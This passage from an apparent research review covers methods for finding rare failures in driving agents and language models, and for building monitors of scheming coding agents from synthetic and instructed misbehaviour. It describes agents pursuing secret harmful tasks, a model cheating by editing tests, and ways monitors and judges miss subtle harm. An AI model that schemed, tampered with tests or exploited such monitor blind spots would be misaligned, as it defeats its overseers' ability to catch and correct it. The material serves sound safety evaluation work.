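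The analysis also revealed an artefact of the search. The noise has to shift the other vehicle's apparent position to the left to cause a collision, but AST first shifted it unnecessarily to the right. A monitor trained on these runs could learn to treat this rightward shift as a warning sign, although natural failures needn't include it.

### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for failures using only a record of whether each run failed, with no score for near misses. An agent fails much more often during training than afterwards, so they trained a neural network on the records from training to predict failures and used it to choose tests for the finished agent.

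One of their agents drives a simulated car and fails if it hits a wall. The other controls a simulated humanoid and fails if the humanoid falls over. Every run starts with a random track shape or body posture. The network predicts the probability of failure from this starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. The team left out the early part of training, when the agents failed very often.

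To find a failure, they drew 1,000 starting conditions for the driver or 10,000 for the humanoid, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median driving agent took 5 runs to fail, compared with 1,000 under plain sampling, and the median humanoid took 33, compared with 110,000. Including the time to train the network, the search was 27 times faster than plain sampling for the driver and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

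They also used the network for importance sampling. They accepted each starting condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, and weighted each failure by the inverse of that acceptance probability. For example, they would test a condition predicted to fail one time in 100 10 times as often as one predicted to fail one time in 10,000. The square root gives the lowest variance when chance still affects the outcome after a run starts. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of 3 with 95% confidence, they needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the driver, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

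### Do weaker and stronger versions fail alike?

The method assumes that an agent in training fails in similar ways to the finished one. For comparison, Uesato and colleagues reran the finished agents on the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. The median humanoid took about 10,000 runs to fail, and one of the five never failed. The conditions that caused failures in training therefore rarely did so in the finished humanoids, but the network had learned something more general from those failures that still applied to the finished agents.

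The failure rates provide another check, because the team measured the true rates with millions of plain runs. An estimate within a factor of 3 of the true rate can still omit failure modes that make up 60% of all failures. Such a large omission is less likely here, because the advantage over plain sampling also held at stricter tolerances.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, independently tested the method on an agent that brakes a car for an obstacle. In one scenario only the car's initial speed varied, and the other added a patch of road with varying grip. They compared the predictor with a simpler model, a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the failures from training, which generates starting conditions similar to those that led to the failures. The table shows the average number of runs needed to find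 a failure.

| Method | Only speed varies | Speed and grip vary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 10,738 | 22,252 |
| Failure predictor | 6 | 36 |
| Mixture fitted to earlier failures | 3,991 | 4 |
| Predictor and mixture in turn | 3 | 5 |

The mixture was the best single method in the second scenario but by far the worse of the two learned methods in the first. Vardhan and Sztipanovits explain that it does poorly when the failures from training are far from those of the finished agent. The predictor may have done better in the first scenario because it only had to learn that higher speeds are more dangerous. If the finished agent fails only above a certain speed, that speed is about 79 miles per hour, based on the failure rate, while the mixture would mostly generate the lower speeds at which weaker versions crashed.

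They also found that the predictor's quality varied widely with the course of training, because agents don't improve steadily. Uesato and colleagues saw the same unevenness across 50 versions of a humanoid from different stages of training, and the last version wasn't reliably the safest. The assumption that weaker and stronger versions fail in similar ways held well enough to speed up the search in these simple tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will find every failure mode.

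### Monitors trained on found failures

None of these studies trains a runtime monitor on failures found by search and then tests it on naturally occurring ones. *CoachNet* (2021) comes close. It trains a predictor on failures from an agent's ordinary training runs to estimate, partway through a run, how likely the agent is to fail if the run continues. A runtime monitor does much the same, but CoachNet uses the predictions to choose situations for further training.

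*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) offers more indirect evidence. It trains a classifier to separate dangerous from safe cases and uses it to build an importance sampling proposal. The method needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach a 10% relative error, and over 600 times fewer when estimating the error rate of traffic sign recognition software. Such savings would be hard to achieve if the classifier had learned the wrong region of dangerous cases. But the classifier receives the disturbances as input, whereas an agent's monitor usually has to infer the danger from the agent's behaviour.

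Uesato and colleagues used their plain runs only to measure the true failure rates. At the median rates, those runs would have included about 5,000 natural failures for a driving agent and 180 for a humanoid, so the researchers could also have set a threshold on the predictor and measured its recall on these failures.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Vehicle testers always have probabilities for their disturbances, but these are often assumptions. Koren and colleagues, for example, assumed that a pedestrian holds course on average, and they note that real behaviour could depend on the car's position and the pedestrian's attentiveness. Only the lane-change study used a model fitted to hundreds of thousands of recorded events. Nobody can write down the probability that a coding agent will receive a particular request with a particular set of files, but a company with millions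 of recorded tasks from real use can sample from them at random.

Uesato and colleagues' method needs only such random draws, because its weights depend solely on the probability of accepting a task. This makes it the most promising of these methods for coding agents. Suppose an older version of the agent destroyed data once in 10,000 runs and the new version does so once in a million. Ten million runs would yield about 1,000 failures from the old version to train a predictor on, but only about 10 from the new one. The developer could then use the predictor to score recorded tasks and run the new version on the risky ones, using copies of the original files.

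This would work only if the task itself makes a failure more likely. If the danger comes from a rare event during the run, such as a command that times out, choosing tasks won't make failures much more common. The old and new versions could also fail for different reasons. If the old version deleted files because it misread folder names, and the new one deletes them because it wrongly concludes that it has permission, the predictor will select the wrong tasks. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside their method, which at most doubles the number of runs needed. But at one failure per million runs, plain sampling would take millions of runs to reveal such an error.

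Defining a failure is also easier in a simulator. Two cars have collided if their shapes overlap, and the humanoid has fallen if its head is less than 0.7 metres from the ground. A script can check which files a coding agent deleted, but not which of them the user meant to keep. A score for near misses is even harder to define. The discrepancy in turn length was an obvious choice for the flight software, but Moss and colleagues found that even this was a noisy measure of how close a run came to failing.

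Language-model agents also make far more random choices in a run. The lane-change study altered the distributions of two quantities, while the highway study worked with about 500 quantities and saved much less. Corso, Kim and colleagues say that earlier adaptive importance sampling methods don't scale well to long sequences of decisions. A tester could follow Feng and colleagues and alter only the critical moments, such as steps where the agent is about to run a command that can delete something. The tester would at least have exact probabilities for these steps, because a language model calculates a probability for every token it generates.

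## Experiments on sampling rare failures from language models

A language model picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so it can refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and then comply. A failure can also be rare because few inputs cause it, so its overall rate depends on how often each input occurs and how likely the model is to fail on it. Suppose the coding agent destroys data in one run in a million. It might do so whenever it receives one very unusual request, which the developer would have to find. It might instead have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so on any request, in which case the developer would have to run ordinary requests an enormous number of times to see a failure.

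### Rare inputs

In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied very small models that always output the most probable next token, so the only randomness was in the input, a string of independently drawn tokens. They estimated how often a random input would make the model output a particular token. Some of their methods search for inputs that produce the token and weight them, and another extrapolates from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared these methods on models with one to four layers, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The search methods often found no input that produced the token and returned zero. Parulekar and Liu's method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations, returns zero less often. But the activations it ends with may not correspond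 to any text, in which case a developer couldn't turn them into examples for a monitor that reads text.

Jones and colleagues (2025) asked how bad the worst query would be once a model had received far more queries than its developers could test. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each query in a test set. They then applied extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to the largest of these probabilities to forecast the largest one among many more queries. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), repeated sampling took too much compute, so Jones and colleagues instead used the probability of one fixed, handwritten answer. That probability always underestimates the probability of a harmful answer in general, because a model can word the same harmful information in many ways.

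### How often safe models fail on repeated sampling

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model's random answer to a given query is harmful. They first measured how much a single test misses. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, added no tricks to get around the models' safety training, and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five models. A fine-tuned language model acted as the judge and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with a score of at least 0.75 counting as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

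| Model | One answer, always using the most probable token | At least one of 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

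Some of the increase could come from errors by the judge. If it wrongly marked one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would have at least one "harmful" answer among 10,000 even if the model always refused. The judge seems to be more accurate than that, since for 82% of requests it marked none of Olmo-3-7B's 10,000 answers as harmful. If its error rate is the same for all requests and models, it is at most about one in 50,000, and errors alone could explain no more than 18% of requests for any model, far below the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

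### A steered model as the proposal

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. They sample from a steered version of the model, shifting its internal activations while it writes so that harmful answers become more common. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but these differ more from the harmful answers the original model would give, so the importance weights become more uneven. Two adjustments bring the steered model closer to the original.

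One safeguard against large weights is mixing, which samples each token from an average of the steered and original models' probabilities, with a share α for the original. No single token can then have a weight above 1/α. This is a weaker safeguard than Hesterberg's mixture, which limits the weight of the whole trajectory to 1/α. With mixing at every token and α at 50%, the limit on the weight of a 20-token answer is 2²⁰, or about a million.

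The other adjustment is switching, in which the steered model writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. After the switch, each token has the same probability under the proposal as under the original model, so the weight depends only on those first tokens. This should work well for refusals, because a model often refuses in its first few words. It would work less well for a coding agent that behaves normally for an hour before it deletes something.

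Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point using the objective from the cross-entropy method. They sample answers to a tenth of the requests under randomly chosen settings, then pick the setting that gives the harmful answers the highest weighted log-likelihood, as in that method's refitting step. They can score a new setting without any new samples, using only the probabilities of the existing answers under that setting. Unlike the full cross-entropy method, this version has no threshold that rises from near misses to failures, so it works only if some of the random settings already produce harmful answers.

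With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. These figures exclude the samples used to choose the settings.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest answers. At a probability of one in 10,000, the 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference value is very uncertain. The comparison also excludes requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference value will be at least ten times too high. For one request, the method estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm.

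Angell and colleagues also had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and paraphrasing often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They confirmed this by plain sampling on 100 requests, with 100 samples per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests, and to 61% when each request was replaced by its riskiest paraphrase. The failure probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to prevalence, which depends on how real users phrase their requests.

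The same data can be used to forecast whether any new queries will have a failure probability above a given level. If a share s of the tested queries is above that level, the chance that at least one of n new queries is too is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The forecasts matched the results on held-out queries well. But the team split the paraphrases at random, so for nearly every held-out query, the same request had been tested in different words. Queries from new users would differ more from the tested ones.

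### Training a proposal without examples of the failure

A developer needs examples of the behaviour to build a steered proposal, and samples that show the behaviour to choose the proposal's settings. When a failure happens once in a billion outputs, such examples are what the developer is trying to obtain in the first place. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. They update the copy's weights to increase a surrogate, a quantity that is informative even for outputs without the failure. In most of their experiments, the rare event is a particular token appearing anywhere in the output, and the surrogate is that token's average log-probability over all positions.

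Making the event common isn't enough, as their formula for the error shows. Let r be the share of the proposal's outputs that contain the event, and let D be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how unevenly the proposal has amplified the different ways the event can happen. After N samples,

squared relative error = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

In the one-dimensional example with a proposal mean of 5, r is 0.5 and D is about 2.35, which gives the 5.7 per draw found earlier. If the proposal amplified every failure by the same factor, D would be zero and the error would depend only on r.

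D is hard to measure from samples for the same reason that a missed failure mode can't be detected from the weights. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy's next-token probabilities and the original model's at every step. They raise the penalty when the effective sample size falls below a target. Once at least 10% of outputs contain the event, they calculate the effective sample size from those outputs alone.

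They tested 319 events with probabilities down to one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). For some of the GPT-2 results, the table shows how many outputs each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. The last column includes the 38,400 outputs per event used for training.

| Event | Probability | Plain outputs | Outputs from the trained proposal | Saving in computing time |
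|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, anywhere in 50 (average of ten events) | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,100 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in a fixed order, within 10 | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three tokens in a fixed order, within 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,000 | 256 | 0.4 times |

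For single tokens in the range of the first row, the saving stayed above 800 times at every accuracy level shown and at all three output lengths (10, 30 and 50 tokens). For events as common as one in 10,000, training takes more computation than it saves. The savings are smaller for three tokens partly because those events are more common. Events that allow any order are also harder to sample, even at similar probabilities, because the proposal has to cover six orders. For events with a probability of a few in a million, the trained proposal needed about 1,000 times fewer outputs than plain sampling when the order was fixed and about 200 times fewer when any order was allowed.

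Yang and colleagues chose single tokens because they could check the answers. Along any ordinary output, they can add up the probability at each step that the token appears there for the first time. Averaging this sum over many outputs gives the probability of the event, and for the rarest GPT-2 events with 50 tokens their reference values have a relative error below 1%. This check makes their experiment a much stricter test than the one by Angell and colleagues, but it also makes importance sampling unnecessary for such events. A database deletion has no comparable shortcut, so the more than 800-fold saving may not carry over.

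The surrogate also has to cover every failure mode. For an agent that destroys data, Yang and colleagues suggest using the probability of a delete command, though some harmless runs also contain one. Harmless runs with a high surrogate value only waste samples. Failures with a low value are a bigger problem, because training can make them even rarer in the proposal, and the penalty can't reverse this. In the earlier coding agent example, one of the three failure modes is an old copy overwriting newer files, which involves no delete command. The proposal would probably miss that mode. If so, a monitor trained on its outputs would get no examples of it.

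### Sampling from the original model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) uses a method related to multilevel splitting that needs no proposal distribution. The original model writes many outputs in parallel and pauses at fixed points. At each pause, the algorithm groups similar unfinished outputs and gives every group about the same number of continuations. It copies outputs in small groups and drops some in large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but it is precise only if outputs in the same group have similar chances of ending in a failure.

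Early in an output, a harm score is a poor predictor of how the text will end, so Liu and colleagues group samples by the model's internal activations at first and by the harm score later. In their main test, a model with 33 million parameters wrote stories, and a classifier rated about one in 80,000 as toxic. They did 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. With the best grouping, the variance was 2.16 times lower than with plain sampling. Grouping by the harm score alone was worse than plain sampling, with an efficiency of 0.38.

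They also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this task. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, while plain sampling with the same number of outputs would have about 2.9 in 100,000. This makes the method only about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling on this prompt, compared with 10 to 20 times in its own paper. The 0.6 figure is imprecise because there were only forty repetitions and a few very high estimates largely determine the standard deviation. Still, the efficiency gain clearly depends on the model and the task.

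Weighted ensemble sampling was much better than plain sampling at producing toxic stories, though its probability estimates were only modestly more precise. With the best grouping, 77% of the final stories were toxic, and only about 3% of runs produced none, whereas plain sampling would produce none in about 84% of runs of this size. The estimates still varied from run to run by more than the probability itself. This suggests that the thousands of toxic stories in a run descended from only a few openings, as can happen in multilevel splitting.

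Weighted outputs from the original model also remain useful if the definition of a failure changes. On another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that about seven times as many stories counted as toxic. When they reused the old samples, the steered proposal's estimate was 58% too low, while the estimate from one of the weighted ensembles was off by 1%. This helps developers, who often revise their definition of a failure after reading the first examples.

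Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from physics called transition path sampling. The algorithm takes a finished output, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours extreme scores. The method combines outputs collected under several strengths of this preference, using weights that depend only on the score, not on a product of token probabilities. Dorman and colleagues used it to search for unusually hard-to-read stories from a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories.

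Yang and colleagues ran the technique on their single-token events, giving it 1.38 times the computing time of their own method. It accurately estimated the probabilities of moderately frequent events but found no instance of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They were testing a rival to their own method, but the result is plausible because rewriting the end of an existing output makes it easy to find variants of that output but hard to reach a very different kind of failure.

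### How to score an estimate

Which of these methods looks best depends on the error measure. The table gives the error under three common measures for an estimate that is ten times too high, ten times too low, or zero.

| Measure | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared relative error | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Absolute error in the base-10 logarithm | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
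| Itakura–Saito loss | 1.4 | 6.7 | Infinite |

Importance sampling is usually evaluated by squared relative error, which barely penalizes an estimate that misses most failures. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a probability of about one in 10 billion. Their estimates of this probability were widely scattered, mostly too low, and the worst of all those they plotted, yet this event showed the largest improvement over plain sampling when measured by squared error. They therefore report the 95th percentile of the logarithmic error.

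Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. When the loss penalized both about equally, their splitting method did better than the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates more, the earlier method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a failure is rare enough to ignore should probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

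Even the reference values are uncertain at these probabilities. Wu and Hilton estimated them from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in that sample, which gives a relative error of 48%.

### Searching for prompts and tasks that cause failures

In 2024, ASTPrompter applied adaptive stress testing, a directed search method previously used to test vehicles, to language models. It used reinforcement learning to train one language model to write prompts that draw toxic text from another. The training also rewarded prompts to which the tested model assigns a high probability.

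Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, also use Monte Carlo tree search, but they reward only failures, regardless of how likely the prompt is. Each point in the tree is a question with a checkable answer. The search either moves to a topic it has hardly covered or makes small changes to the current question. When the search started with questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, GPT-4o-mini got 65% of the questions wrong, and Llama-3.1-8B got 86% wrong. These failures are common, and the method can't yet look for failures such as an agent exceeding its permissions, because it needs questions with checkable answers.

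Huang and colleagues' method of sorting the failures is more useful for monitors. A language model describes what went wrong in each failure, and an algorithm clusters the failures by both the question and this description. Clustering by question alone would mostly separate topics. They then pair failures at the edge of a cluster with the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, to find where the failure mode ends. Such pairs would make good training data for a monitor, for the same reason that clean twins helped Kale and Vishwanath's probes.

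*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) studies how to choose which tasks to test an agent on when the number of runs is limited. It uses 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks. Each task has an impact score for how much harm a failure would do, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action. The algorithm, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution over each task's failure rate. Before every run, it draws a rate from each distribution, multiplies it by the task's impact score and picks the task with the highest result. The version that did best with few runs also uses logistic regression to predict the failure rates of untried tasks from features such as whether they involve a payment.

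With 50 runs, this version found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a search with perfect knowledge could have found, compared with 25% when all tasks were run equally often. A simpler rule achieved much of this improvement. It usually picked the task with the highest product of impact score and observed failure rate, and it found 82%.

At least a quarter of the recorded runs were failures, judging by the impact-weighted total. If the agent failed once in a million runs, even 5,000 runs would almost certainly include no failures, let alone 50, and the algorithm would have little information besides the impact scores. The total also counts every repeated failure on the same task in full. The score with 50 runs corresponds to at least 43 failures, but with up to 17 recorded runs per task, those failures could come from very few tasks and be far from independent.

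### Using sampled failures for a monitor

None of these papers trains or tests a monitor on the failures it samples. Angell and colleagues' method would be the easiest to extend to monitor testing, because it yields complete harmful answers with weights. A developer could run a monitor on these answers and estimate its recall as the flagged answers' share of the total weight. This estimate would apply only to the tested queries. Estimating overall recall would still require sampling queries from real use.

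Steering changes the activations that an activation probe reads, so a probe trained on the steered model's activations could learn to detect the steering. The developer should instead use the activations that the original model would have had if it had written the same answer itself. The developer already produces these when passing each answer through the original model to calculate the weights.

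The judge causes a more serious problem because it decides which outputs count as failures. If it misses a subtle kind of harm, the test set will contain no examples of that harm, and a monitor that also misses it will still appear to have high recall. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that evade the judge.

False alarms by the judge can distort a weighted estimate even more than a plain one. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, the steered model does so 90% of the time, and both otherwise refuse. Harmful answers then have an average weight of about 0.0001, and refusals about 10. If the judge wrongly marks one refusal as harmful among 1,000 samples, the estimated rate of harmful answers rises by 1 percentage point, to about 100 times the true value. That refusal would also carry about 99% of the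 total weight in an estimate of the monitor's recall. A person should therefore read the few "failures" with the largest weights before anyone relies on the result.

These experiments also use small models and short outputs. The largest model that Angell and colleagues tested, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters. They left out reasoning models, and their formula for conversations with more than one turn, which multiplies the weights of all turns, is untested. Yang and colleagues' outputs have at most 50 tokens, while a coding agent can write many thousands in one run. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, if steering added an unnecessary divergence of 0.5 at each of 50 steps, the number of runs needed would grow by a factor of about e²⁵, or 70 billion. Steering only two of those steps would raise it by a factor of about 2.7. To sample rare failures from a coding agent, a developer would therefore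 need to know roughly which steps can lead to one.

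## Experiments on agent monitors built from written and injected failures

A developer who can't sample enough real failures can manufacture them in three main ways. A language model can write a whole trajectory, including the user's request and the results of every command, in which a coding agent destroys data. The developer can instead tell an agent to destroy data and let it act, either in a simulated environment where another model makes up the results or in a sandbox that runs real code. Or the developer can insert the destructive step into the record of an ordinary session.

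These failures differ in how much of the trajectory is real. A fully written trajectory contains nothing real, and a file listed in one step may be missing from the next. An inserted failure is surrounded by a real user's requests and real files, but usually nothing in the earlier steps led to it. In one real failure, by contrast, a coding agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled Windows junctions. Those misleading folders were there before the deletion, and a monitor might have learned to treat them as a warning.

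### STRIDE and Gloom

Storf and colleagues made their 2,000 training trajectories with two pipelines, STRIDE and Gloom, 1,000 with each. STRIDE builds a scenario by combining entries from lists of 77 settings, 376 user tasks and 73 misaligned goals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the full trajectory in a single response. Claude Sonnet 4 then rates how likely the trajectory is to come from a real test environment. If the rating is below 7 out of 10, Gemini gets Claude's criticism and tries again, usually three or four times.

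At first, this loop tended to remove the failures, because Claude flagged the misbehaviour as the unrealistic part of the trajectory and Gemini then left it out of the next version. The team fixed this by telling the models to ignore the misaligned actions when judging and improving realism.

Gloom uses two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One plays an agent with an ordinary task and a secret goal, and the other plays the computer and makes up a plausible result for each command. An earlier stage writes several ways to misbehave in each scenario, so the agent doesn't keep repeating the simplest one. Gloom can also produce difficult harmless examples, such as an agent that makes clumsy mistakes. Its trajectories have a median length of about 21,800 tokens, compared with 4,500 for STRIDE, and more often spread the misbehaviour over several steps.

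### Tests with outcomes checked by code

The 7,500 test trajectories came from ControlArena, an open-source collection of environments in which agents run real code. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together produced 1,500 trajectories in each of five environments. The tasks involved a Linux command line, cloud configuration, code for running AI models, and office tools such as email and calendars. In half of the trajectories, the agent had a secret harmful task, and a script confirmed that the agent had completed it. The monitor didn't receive the secret instruction or the agent's private reasoning. It rated each trajectory's suspiciousness from 1 to 10.

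Storf and colleagues measured partial AUROC, the area under the ROC curve at false positive rates below 20%, divided by 0.2. This is the monitor's average recall over that range. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.1.

The researchers first tried 15 prompts on three models and picked the combination that scored best on each synthetic dataset. The one picked on STRIDE scored 0.866 on the test trajectories, and the one picked on Gloom scored 0.853. Prompts that did better on synthetic data generally did better on the test trajectories, so the written failures shared some features with those that agents carried out in real environments.

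Further work on the best prompts mostly didn't help. The team refined them by hand, studying the errors and testing five new versions per round, and also used programs that rewrite prompts automatically. Only hand refinement on STRIDE gave a significant improvement. On Gloom, hand refinement raised the best prompt's score on the synthetic data but not in the test, a sign of overfitting. One automatically optimised prompt shows how this can happen, as it contains separate rules for content moderation, recruitment and resource allocation, which are of little use for judging cloud configurations.

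The highest score on the full test set, 0.895, did come from hand refinement, but that refinement started from a one-sentence prompt. Picking the highest of many test scores also overstates how well the chosen prompt performs, and a developer with only synthetic data couldn't have known which prompt to pick.

The difference between synthetic and test data may not be limiting the scores. When Storf and colleagues chose and refined a prompt on 1,000 separate ControlArena trajectories, it scored only 0.81. But they did only one round of refinement, and these failures were also instructed, so the experiment doesn't show how much natural failures would help.

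### Fine-tuned monitors

A prompt affects how a model judges every trajectory, so changing the prompt to fix one kind of error often causes others. Fine-tuning can make more local changes. Providers of the leading closed models rejected the scheming data for fine-tuning, so Storf and colleagues used an open model, Kimi K2.6. They trained it on all 2,000 synthetic trajectories to answer 1 for harmless ones and 10 for scheming. The table shows partial AUROC in each test environment.

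| Environment | Untuned | Best of 15 prompts | Refined by hand | Refined automatically | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| Office assistant | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Cloud configuration | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.949 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Code for running AI models | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.655 | 0.737 |
| Longer office tasks | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.739 | 0.833 | 0.826 |

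Overall, the fine-tuned monitor scored 0.907, within the best prompt's confidence interval of 0.897 to 0.917. Automatic refinement did better than the best prompt on longer office tasks and worse on code for running AI models, but scores in these two environments are the noisiest. The test left out trajectories longer than 24,000 tokens, including 45% of the longer office tasks, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

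The training method may have limited how well fine-tuning worked. Because the only target answers were 1 and 10, training at higher learning rates made the model give almost no other scores. At the highest rate, about 87% of its scores on held-out synthetic data were 1 or 10 after 80 steps, and it could no longer rank trajectories by how suspicious they were. Storf and colleagues therefore chose a very low learning rate, and they regard the result as a lower limit on what fine-tuning can achieve.

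Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that builds monitors for coding agents, is more positive about fine-tuning in *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (May 2026). Its method is to train an open model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning about trajectories, then improve the open model with reinforcement learning. The agenda reports "clear improvements" from fine-tuning and from averaging several monitors, but gives no figures. More elaborate ideas, such as having two monitors debate a trajectory, hadn't beaten averaging.

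### Balanced classes and instructed misbehaviour

Using equal numbers of harmless and scheming trajectories doesn't distort partial AUROC, but it leaves relatively few harmless ones for measuring false alarms. The ControlArena test has about 3,750 harmless trajectories. If a monitor flagged none of them, the upper limit on its false positive rate would be 0.08% by the rule of three, which allows up to 8,000 false alarms in 10 million harmless runs.

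The average score also depends on the five environments having equal shares. The best Kimi prompt averages 0.89 across them, but a company whose agents mostly edit code for running AI models should expect a score closer to 0.75.

Agents rarely scheme unprompted, so developers tell them to misbehave, which means the developers choose the failures. The ControlArena tasks had to be clearly harmful and checkable by a script, so the test contains no failures that are ambiguous or leave no checkable trace. It also covers only agents that had a second task. An agent that destroys data through carelessness has no such task, so a monitor that looks for a hidden purpose could miss the failure.

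The harmless runs also differ from the failures in that their agents had no second task. A monitor could score well just by noticing that an agent did something unrelated to its main task. To test for this, a developer could give some agents a harmless second task, hide that instruction from the monitor as well, and see how many of these runs the monitor flags.

### Leaving out unsuccessful attempts

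The agent didn't complete its secret task in about 49% of the ControlArena runs that had one. Storf and colleagues excluded these runs because their checks couldn't distinguish an agent that had tried and failed from one that had ignored the instruction. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves recall on failed attempts unknown. If a monitor caught 90% of the completed tasks and every excluded run contained an attempt, its recall on all attempts could be anywhere from 46% to 95%.

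Failed attempts could be easier to catch because they leave errors behind, or harder because the agent never reaches the most harmful step. A developer would want to catch them either way, since an agent that tried to destroy data once may succeed next time.

Storf and colleagues suggest that future work could use confirmed failed attempts as difficult harmless examples. Evidence in *HACKTRACE*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), suggests that this would be a mistake if the monitor is meant to catch attempts. They collected 173,561 trajectories in which the model Qwen3-8B solved programming problems after being told to pass the tests by any means. In some trajectories the model tried to cheat, for example by changing the tests. They trained one set of monitors to recognise any attempt to cheat. They trained another to recognise only successful cheating, where the program passed the visible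 tests but failed hidden ones, and to treat all other attempts as harmless.

When the model could edit the tests, monitors trained to flag all attempts to cheat distinguished these attempts from honest solutions to the same problem with an AUROC between 0.946 and 0.998. Most monitors trained to flag only successful attempts scored between 0.13 and 0.33, far below chance, and the best reached 0.65. Only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in this part of the training data had succeeded, so these monitors learned from thousands of failed attempts to treat cheating as harmless. When the tests were read-only, about 79% of attempts succeeded, and the best monitors did well with either kind of training.

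Jiang and colleagues also show that a developer could overlook the problem if the test set has no failed attempts. Several monitors trained only on successes had an AUROC above 0.9 at recognising successful cheating. Leaving failed attempts out, as Storf and colleagues did, is much less damaging than labelling them harmless, but it means their test can't show whether the monitors catch failed attempts.

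### Filters with the monitor's blind spots

Manufactured data need filtering because models don't always write the failure the developer asked for. A filter model similar to the monitor will tend to reject the failures that the monitor would miss.

Suppose a pipeline writes 1,000 genuine failures, of which 700 are obvious and 300 subtle. The monitor catches 95% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, so its true recall is 75.5%. A filter with the same detection rates keeps 665 obvious failures and 90 subtle ones. The monitor's recall on this filtered set is 87% if the filter and the monitor make their errors independently within each group, and 100% if they miss exactly the same failures.

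Storf and colleagues reduce this bias by giving the filter information that the monitor doesn't get. In Gloom, the filter gets the secret instruction and only has to check whether the agent carried it out. In STRIDE, the model that wrote the trajectory also lists the messages that contain the misbehaviour, and the filter checks that list. In the example, a filter that recognised 95% of each group would keep 665 obvious failures and 285 subtle ones, and the measured recall would again be 75.5%.

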